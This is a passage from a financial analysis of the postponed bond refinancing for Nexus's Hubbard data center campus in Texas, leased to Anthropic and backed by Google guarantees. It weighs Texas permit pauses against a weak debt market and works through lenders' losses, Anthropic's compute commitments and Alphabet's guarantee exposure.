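State tax policy could also affect a campus with its own power. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of $3.3 billion for 2028 and 2029, and Abbott had said he would work with the legislature to repeal some exemptions, according to DLA Piper. If Hubbard qualifies for the exemption but loses it, the 6.25% state sales tax would add $62.5 million to every $1 billion of equipment bought afterward. Whoever buys the chips would pay much of that, since chips are the largest purchase.

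The pauses could also help Hubbard. If Texas holds back hundreds of competing projects, a campus with its own power and all its permits becomes rarer and easier to lease to another tenant. A bond buyer confident about the permits might therefore see the grid pause as good news, but would still have to consider that Nexus could not quickly turn to the grid if its own plant ran late.

### How weak was the market for data center debt?

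Investors had already bought a lot of AI-related debt. Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies and developers would borrow more than $570 billion worldwide in 2026, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. AI-related junk bonds totaled $45.6 billion by early November, according to 新浪网's *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a reposted Chinese blog article, which is a weak source. The September sale alone would have equaled 11% to 15% of that total, and refinancing the whole bridge loan with bonds would have equaled 31%. Funds usually limit how much they hold in one industry, so a sale that large would have needed new buyers or a higher yield.

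Yields were rising, and by October the junior debt on Anthropic's chips yielded more than 10%. Hubbard's bonds would be senior debt and should yield less. But if Nexus had to refinance the whole $14 billion at 10%, it would owe $1.4 billion a year in interest, about $315 million more than at 7.75%. It would have to pay this out of rent that Anthropic has already agreed to, and could pass on the extra cost only if the leases allow it.

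Press reports also describe a halt in new AI high-yield deals from the end of September. *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026) reports that in October AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, which build or power data centers, paused or withdrew plans to list their shares. This is only supporting evidence, because Mark writes for an investment blog and share listings can fail for different reasons than bond sales.

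Lenders were still providing some financing for AI in October, when the North Star and Volta debt came to market at high interest rates. Money therefore seems to have been available, but at rates that were unattractive to a borrower that could wait.

Bond buyers had also accepted weak terms on earlier deals. In October 2025, Morgan Stanley published a list of protections it wanted in data center bonds, according to Sina (新浪网). The first was that the tenant start paying rent once the developer hands over the building's shell, whether or not it has power. Only one of 20 data center junk bonds had that protection. The protection matters especially at Hubbard, where Nexus has to supply the power itself and a late power plant could delay the rent on a finished building.

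### Which cause fits the dates better?

| Date in 2026 | Texas | Hubbard and the debt market |
|---|---|---|
| August 3–5 | Abbott pauses grid connections | Financial Times reports the plan to refinance with bonds |
| By August 19 | Grid pause in force | Eagle Point's $1.3bn loan closes; Nexus commits to build |
| September 1–20 | Grid pause in force | Planned month of the bond sale |
| September 21 | Abbott pauses environmental permits | No Hubbard bonds sold |
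| End of September | Both pauses in force | New AI high-yield deals reportedly stop |
| Mid-October | Advocacy groups report that permits are still being issued | Three companies have paused or withdrawn share listings |
| October 28 | Both pauses in force | Bloomberg reports that the sale is on hold |
| November 3 | Abbott loses to Hinojosa | Bond sale still on hold |
| November 13 | Abbott's office clears permit reviews to resume | No sign of a revived sale |

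The grid pause is unlikely to have been the main cause. Two weeks after Abbott announced it, Eagle Point had closed a loan that ranks behind all the bank debt, and Nexus had committed to build. Eagle Point stood to lose money before the bondholders did, so it had more reason to worry about the pause. It may have agreed on terms before August 3 and been reluctant to back out, but a lender that thought the pause could stop the campus would probably have tried to withdraw.

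The timing of the permit pause fits better. It came in the month of the planned sale and could directly affect a gas-powered campus. At the least, the banks would have had to revise the documents they give to investors and answer new questions. That could easily have pushed the sale into October, when the market was worse.

There may be a routine reason the bonds weren't on sale in the first three weeks of September. Nexus needed a credit rating first, and it had closed the last part of its financing only in August. Neither the permit pause nor the reported halt in deals explains the timing. The banks wanted a quick sale, but Nexus had little reason to hurry. Bonds usually deliver all their cash at once, while a developer can draw a construction loan as the bills arrive. If Nexus had sold $6 billion of bonds at 9% and kept the money in the bank at 4%, it would have lost up to $300 million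 a year, depending on how much it had not yet spent or used to repay the loan.

Market weakness best explains why the sale stayed on hold. If new AI high-yield deals did stop everywhere, the Texas permit pause can't have been the whole reason, because it didn't directly affect projects in other states. The banks' long search for buyers of the Oracle debt also shows that the market weakened before Abbott acted.

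The two causes are connected, though, because a pause in Texas could unsettle investors in the whole industry. About a quarter of planned US AI construction is there, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites. The November election made the two causes even harder to separate. 新浪网 treats its result as a new danger for the 19 junk bonds that don't require rent before a building has power.

The result came too late to have caused the postponement, but it may help explain why the sale did not go ahead when permit reviews resumed. Neither Nexus nor the banks appear to have announced a sale or a credit rating by early December.

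### What can Nexus and the banks do now?

They can wait, since each month of construction removes some of the completion risk, and ERCOT's December report may settle part of the uncertainty in Texas. The legislature will take longer. Its regular session lasts at most 140 days, so it should end around the end of May 2027. If the unconfirmed report of a one-year bridge loan is right, Nexus would have less than three months after that to sell the bonds before the loan came due in August.

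Selling the bonds in parts, as Bloomberg described, would require less money from investors at any one time. Four sales of $3.5 billion would each be much smaller than Meridian's. The August plan already involved several bonds, so the main change is a slower pace. The first buyers would take the most construction risk and would want rules on how much debt Nexus could add later with an equal claim on the campus. Later buyers would be lending to a more complete project. But sales spread over a full year from October 2026 would continue past an August maturity, so this approach probably also requires more time from the banks.

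The banks could also sell the loans privately to credit funds or insurers. A private sale can be quicker than a public bond and may not need a public rating, but the buyers would expect a higher return for taking a large loan that is hard to resell. If, for example, the bridge loan paid 7.5% and had a year left, a fund that wanted 9% would pay about 98.6 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose roughly $14 million for every $1 billion they sold. The fund would also face the same question about how Nexus will repay the loan in a year, and might insist on a longer loan.

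Extending the bridge loan would solve the timing problem, but it would leave the banks with the debt they wanted to sell. They might agree anyway, because calling in a loan on a half-built campus could leave them owning it. Some data center loans already last much longer than a year, and PFI's *DC deals go short* mentions an Oracle deal that could run for six years. Even a few extra months would help at Hubbard, since Nexus expects to finish the first building in October 2027. If Google's guarantee starts separately for each lease, at least part of it would be in force for bonds sold after that date.

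More guarantees would help most if they covered the construction period. Google could promise to finish the campus or start its guarantee earlier, but it reportedly gave only the minimum the banks needed the first time and would probably want a larger stake in return. Anthropic could instead agree to start paying rent on a fixed date, even if the power plant was late. It has the cash to do so after its stock listing, but it would take on a risk that Nexus now bears and would have little reason to agree without lower rent or some other concession.

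## Who loses money if the project fails?

If the Hubbard project fails, the owners lose money first, then the HoldCo lenders, and then the banks. Google's guarantee protects them only if Anthropic misses payments after the campus opens. If the project fails in some other way, Google loses money mainly as a part-owner.

The HoldCo lenders could lose everything they lent if the campus's sale price falls slightly short. Suppose Nexus has drawn the whole $14 billion bridge loan and none of the revolving facility, as most of the examples below assume. The HoldCo lenders get their full $1.3 billion back if the campus sells for $15.3 billion, but nothing if it sells for $14 billion, which is only 8.5% less. The banks lose money only if it sells for less than $14 billion.

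### Construction runs late or over budget

At an assumed interest rate of 7%, a six-month delay would add this much interest on a fully drawn bridge loan:

$14 billion × 7% × 0.5 years = $490 million

The cost would be lower if Nexus had not yet drawn all the money, or if some buildings opened on time and earned rent.

Nexus would owe the $490 million but might not have to raise all of it. Construction contracts often require a contractor to pay for delays it causes, up to a limit. Nexus may also have a cash reserve for interest, and it could draw on the revolving facility, which would use about half of that facility. Hubbard's construction contracts and any reserves are not public. If these sources ran out, the owners would have to add cash or the banks lend more.

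If the banks lent the money to pay the extra interest, the owners and HoldCo lenders would still bear the cost, because the new debt would rank ahead of them. Suppose the finished campus is worth $15.5 billion. Without the delay, all the lenders get their money back and the owners keep $200 million. With the delay, the banks take $14.49 billion, which leaves $1.01 billion for the HoldCo lenders. The owners lose their $200 million, the HoldCo lenders lose $290 million, and the banks lose nothing.

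A cost overrun could do more damage. An overrun of 10% of the $16.3 billion package would be $1.6 billion, more than the whole HoldCo loan. If the owners couldn't pay, the banks would have to choose between selling an unfinished campus and paying to finish it. For example, if the banks had lent $10 billion and could sell the unfinished site for $6 billion, they would lose $4 billion. If they instead spent another $8 billion to finish it and then sold it for $16 billion, they would lose $2 billion, so they would probably finish it. The HoldCo lenders would get nothing either way.

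Anthropic would normally owe no rent during a delay, but it could lose money if its chips arrived before the buildings were ready. Chips for 500 MW would cost about $17 billion at the price of Anthropic's earlier chip deal. Leaving them idle for six months of a five-year lease would waste about $1.7 billion, more than three times the extra interest. Anthropic tries to avoid this by securing buildings early and committing to most of the chips later, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

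### Anthropic stops paying after the campus opens

Once Google's guarantee is in force, who loses money depends largely on its size. Suppose Anthropic defaults, Google pays a termination fee to end its obligation, and the campus then sells for $8 billion. The senior lenders could be the banks or the bond buyers who replaced them.

| Google's fee | Senior lenders lose | HoldCo lenders lose | Left for the owners |
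|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0bn | $1.3bn | Nothing |
| $4bn | $2.0bn | $1.3bn | Nothing |
| $8bn | Nothing | Nothing | $0.7bn |
| $14bn | Nothing | Nothing | $6.7bn |

Google might recover some of its fee. Under the Lake Mariner terms, it would receive a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the cost of the site. If Hubbard cost $16.3 billion, a $14 billion fee would give Google 86% of the company, and therefore about $5.8 billion of the money left for the owners. An $8 billion fee would give it about half of the company, but little money would be left for the owners.

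The HoldCo lenders would usually do better if Google took over the leases than if it paid a termination fee. Full rent would keep coming in, and some could reach them after the senior lenders were paid. The senior lenders would take all of a small termination fee. Google's interests could conflict with the HoldCo lenders', because Google would pay the fee if that cost less than running or subletting the campus.

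### The bridge loan falls due and no one will refinance it

Lenders can lose money here even if Anthropic pays on time, because a failed refinancing would not trigger Google's guarantee.

The banks would probably extend the loan. If they extended the $14 billion for five years at 7% when investors wanted 10% for the same risk, the loan would be worth about 88.6 cents on the dollar, and banks that sold it would lose $1.6 billion in total. Banks that kept it could still collect every payment, but they would earn less than the market rate.

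The banks would try to pass this cost on to Nexus. They could demand a higher rate and take all the cash left after running costs, which would leave nothing for the HoldCo lenders or the owners. If the interest rate on the HoldCo loan were 12% and Nexus added the unpaid interest to the debt, the $1.3 billion would grow to about $1.8 billion in three years. The HoldCo lenders would be owed more but could collect it only if the campus was worth enough.

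HoldCo lenders commonly have a claim on the borrower's shares in the project company. If that is true at Hubbard, Eagle Point and its partners could take control of the campus from Nexus. They would still have to satisfy the banks, perhaps by putting in more money to protect their own loan.

### Demand for computing falls before the leases end

Anthropic normally has to pay rent whether or not it needs the space, but its customers have no such obligation to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch as a threat to the company's profit margins. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing. If revenue had been about 45% lower and computing costs had stayed the same, it would have had nothing left for salaries or other expenses.

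Anthropic could cut some other costs before it missed a payment at Hubbard. It rents capacity from SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in early 2027. Canceling would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year, probably far more than its rent at Hubbard. A moderate fall in demand might therefore never affect Hubbard's lenders.

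A severe fall would be the worst of the four cases because it would also lower the price of the campus. In the example above, an $8 billion fee from Google protected all the lenders when the campus sold for $8 billion. If the campus sold for $4 billion and Google paid the same fee, the senior lenders would be $2 billion short and the HoldCo lenders would get nothing. The gas engines might hold their value better than the rest of the campus because they have uses outside AI.

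Losses also depend on how much debt remains. If Nexus refinanced the $14 billion at 7% and repaid it in equal annual payments over 15 years, it would owe $9.2 billion after seven years and $6.3 billion after ten. If it paid only interest, it would owe the full $14 billion throughout. Google's maximum payment may also shrink, because its guarantees at other sites fall as tenants pay their rent.

### How much could Eagle Point lose?

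Eagle Point shares the $1.3 billion HoldCo loan with other investors. If it holds 40%, for example, it has $520 million at risk, or 3.7% of the roughly $14 billion it manages.

Investors in Eagle Point's funds would bear most of any loss, not the firm. A fund that bought a large part of the loan could lose much more than 3.7% of its assets, while others might lose nothing. The reports don't show how Eagle Point divided the loan among its funds. The firm would lose management fees and probably some of its reputation, since it has promoted Hubbard as a milestone for its infrastructure lending.

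Eagle Point has probably been paid well for this risk, though the loan's interest rate is undisclosed. If the rate were 12%, the lenders would need more than eight years of simple interest to earn back the $1.3 billion they could lose.

### What has Anthropic disclosed?

The losses in two of the cases depend on whether Anthropic can keep paying. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the best public source on what the company owes.

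By June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. It also had separate purchase commitments of $265.6 billion, and it signed or changed more agreements after June. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion of commitments in the November amendment to come due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year from October 2026, more than double Anthropic's annualized revenue in May.

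Anthropic depends heavily on a few suppliers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end these contracts only if a supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem, though it can cancel some Microsoft capacity that never arrives. But Anthropic uses four families of chips, so it doesn't rely on Google's alone.

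In the filing's disclosure on guarantees, Anthropic acknowledges that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have supported its data centers with money or credit. As Global Data Center Hub reports it, the statement does not name Google or give an amount.

Whether the filing names Hubbard or Nexus is unconfirmed, but some of its terms would fit the site. Anthropic is planning facilities with their own gas-fired power, where it will pay the fuel costs without a cap. Some of its power and data center contracts run for 20 years. If Hubbard has the same fuel terms, higher gas prices would cost Anthropic money but would not directly reduce the income that repays Nexus's lenders.

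The leases Anthropic had signed by June 30 start between 2026 and 2028. If all four Hubbard leases are among them, Anthropic expected its last building there before 2029, which is the year Cleanview gives for that building. But Anthropic may have signed some of the Hubbard leases in July.

### How much does Google guarantee in total?

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet could have had to pay up to $48.0 billion under its signed guarantees of other companies' data center payments, almost three times the total nine months earlier. It had promised another $27.7 billion in guarantees that it had not yet signed, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Alphabet also guarantees payments for power equipment. The table combines Alphabet's second- and third-quarter disclosures, and a dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

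| | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data center guarantees, maximum exposure | $16.9bn | $43.8bn | $48.0bn |
| Liability recorded for them | $69m | $815m | — |
| Liability as a share of the exposure | 0.4% | 1.9% | — |
| Promised data center guarantees | — | — | $27.7bn |
| Power-equipment guarantees | $5.7bn | $7.6bn | $22.8bn |

Alphabet does not name the tenants, so the amount that depends on Anthropic is unknown. Google's original guarantees at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy total $5.9 billion. The full amount is certainly higher, because Google also backs leases at other sites meant for Anthropic. The Information reported in August that Google had guaranteed leases at about ten projects with 2.4 GW of capacity, according to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*. Fluidstack is the tenant in many of these deals, but Alphabet's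 executives focus on the risk that the final customer defaults.

Google's signed guarantees rose by only $4.2 billion between June and September, the quarter in which Nexus completed its financing. If Google signed the Hubbard guarantee in those months, its cap was probably not much more than $4.2 billion. A cap that size would fit the report that Google gave the banks only the minimum they needed, and it would make the 20% stake a more believable payment. At Cipher's price, Google would earn about $1.3 billion for a $4.2 billion guarantee. A 20% stake would be worth that much if the owners' equity at Hubbard were worth $6.5 billion. For a $14 billion guarantee, the equity would have to be worth $21.5 billion.

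But Google may have signed before July, or Hubbard may be among the promised guarantees. About $10 billion of those are for Crux AI, a computing venture between Alphabet and Blackstone, which leaves $17.7 billion for other projects. If The Information's 2.4 GW covers the same projects as the June total, that total works out to about $18 million per megawatt. This is twice the rate at Google's earlier sites and would suggest a much larger guarantee at Hubbard. The cap is therefore uncertain, and the table above shows how much the losses depend on it.

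### Why do the guarantees look so small in the accounts?

The $48.0 billion is the most Alphabet could have to pay if every covered tenant defaulted. The liability on its balance sheet is an estimate of what the guarantees are worth today, given that most tenants will probably pay. Alphabet (2026) explains in its second-quarter filing that it accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone defaults. In simplified form:

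Recorded liability ≈ maximum exposure × chance of default × share of the exposure lost after a default

Suppose Google guarantees $10 billion, the tenant has a 5% chance of defaulting over the life of the lease, and in a default Google would lose 40% of that amount after subletting the space. The liability is $200 million, or 2% of the guarantee. Alphabet's liability in June was 1.9% of its exposure.

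The June figure seems to be based on the assumption that defaults will be rare or that Google will recover most of its money. If a tenant has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, the chance over ten years is almost 10%. A liability of 1.9% would then mean that Google expects to lose only about 20 cents per guaranteed dollar if the tenant defaults. The calculation ignores interest and the gradual fall in Google's exposure, but it shows how quickly the liability could grow if Anthropic's credit got worse. Alphabet would have to record most of that growth as a loss immediately, even if Anthropic had not missed a payment.

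The estimate also doesn't reflect how likely the tenants are to default together. Suppose Google has ten guarantees of $4.8 billion each, with the same 5% chance of default and 40% loss. The expected loss is $960 million whether the ten tenants are unrelated or all depend on one company. But if they all depend on one company, there is a 5% chance that Google loses $19.2 billion at once, which is practically impossible if the tenants are unrelated.

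### Does Google back $35 billion of debt at five sites?

Broadcom appears to guarantee most of a $35 billion loan for chips at five data centers, although Google does back leases at sites meant for Anthropic. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, instead says that Google backs the loan, which it says Anthropic took to lease the chips.

This debt is almost certainly AI XPV Platform's $34.5 billion chip financing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced about $35 billion of debt through other companies' filings and found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Before the deal closed, *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, also described Broadcom as supporting the senior part and reported that the chips would go to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Epoch AI's account agrees with both.

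Google backs Fluidstack's rent at the same sites, but adding the full $35 billion to Google's guarantees would overstate its exposure. The Hubbard guarantee is probably separate from these deals.

### Would one setback hit Google several times?

Critics of these deals worry that too much risk ends up with too few companies. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies it, guarantees its rent and expects to own part of the Hubbard campus. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, Google could lose money in all four roles.

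Google's shares in Anthropic are probably its largest exposure. At the end of June, Alphabet valued one group of its holdings in private companies at $124.3 billion, most of it in one unnamed company. That company is very likely Anthropic. Alphabet had promised a private company up to $20 billion more through 2030 if the company met certain targets, which matches Google's agreement with Anthropic as Zinner describes it. If the $124.3 billion fell by half, Alphabet would lose about $62 billion, which is more than the most it could owe on all its signed data center guarantees and far more than a 20% stake in Hubbard would be worth.

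Anthropic is also a very large customer of Google, with which it must spend $121.3 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $567.7 billion in contracted future revenue. Anthropic's commitment equals about a fifth of that total, though the two amounts may not cover exactly the same contracts.

Critics also call the financing circular because suppliers give Anthropic money that it then spends on their products. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March 2026 agreement while selling it computing. Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic money for its chip rent. The loan notes total $42 billion and charge 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Supplier money can make demand look stronger than it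 is and encourage lenders to finance too many data centers.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers exceeded its computing costs by $7.4 billion. That weakens the claim that suppliers are creating the demand, but Anthropic's later commitments require far more revenue than it had then. Google can also delay some of its promised funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. That would limit Google's losses but leave Anthropic with less cash when Hubbard's lenders needed it to keep paying.

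Google appears able to cover even a $14 billion payment for Hubbard. Its parent, Alphabet, earned $40.58 billion in operating income in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so the payment would take about a third of that quarter's operating income. Roughly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue comes from search, YouTube and its other consumer services, so it would keep earning money if demand for AI computing fell. At the end of June it also had about $162 billion in cash and securities, not counting SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

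In the third quarter, though, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on operations and investment than it took in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). After the results, the price of insuring its debt against default rose to 0.84% a year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*). At that price, insuring $14 billion of Alphabet's debt would cost about $118 million a year. Investors still think a default is unlikely, but they no longer treat the risk as negligible.

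Google also gets something in return for its guarantees. It expects to receive a stake in Hubbard, and its executives believe that chip sales will bring in far more than the guarantees could cost, according to The Information's sources. Alphabet's recorded liability for its guarantees grew by $746 million in the first half of 2026, but it reported a loss of only $77 million on them. Most of the difference probably came from new guarantees for which it received something valuable, such as warrants.

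If a tenant defaults, Google can take over the lease and use the space or sublet it. How much this option and Google's other protections are worth depends on what went wrong:

| Case | Guarantee | Stake in Hubbard | Shares in Anthropic | Chip and cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or over budget | Not yet in force | Loses value | Little effect | Some sales come later |
| Anthropic stops paying | Google pays, up to the cap | Loses value | Large loss likely | Loses a major customer |
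| No refinancing | Google owes nothing | No dividends; may lose value | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Demand falls | Google pays if Anthropic defaults | Large loss possible | Large loss likely | Sales fall across the market |

The concentration argument is weak for a delay or a failed refinancing, because Google's losses would be mostly limited to its stake in Hubbard. The argument is much stronger if Anthropic stops paying. But if Anthropic failed because of its own mistakes while other companies still needed computing, Google could use the campus itself or find another tenant, though it would still lose money on its Anthropic shares.

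The critics are most clearly right about a general fall in demand. Google's shares in Anthropic and its stake in Hubbard would lose value just as its cloud sales fell, and it would have less use for an extra data center. Google could probably still pay, so the senior lenders should receive whatever it promised them. The HoldCo lenders would have much less protection, because even a payment that was significant for Google could leave nothing for them.
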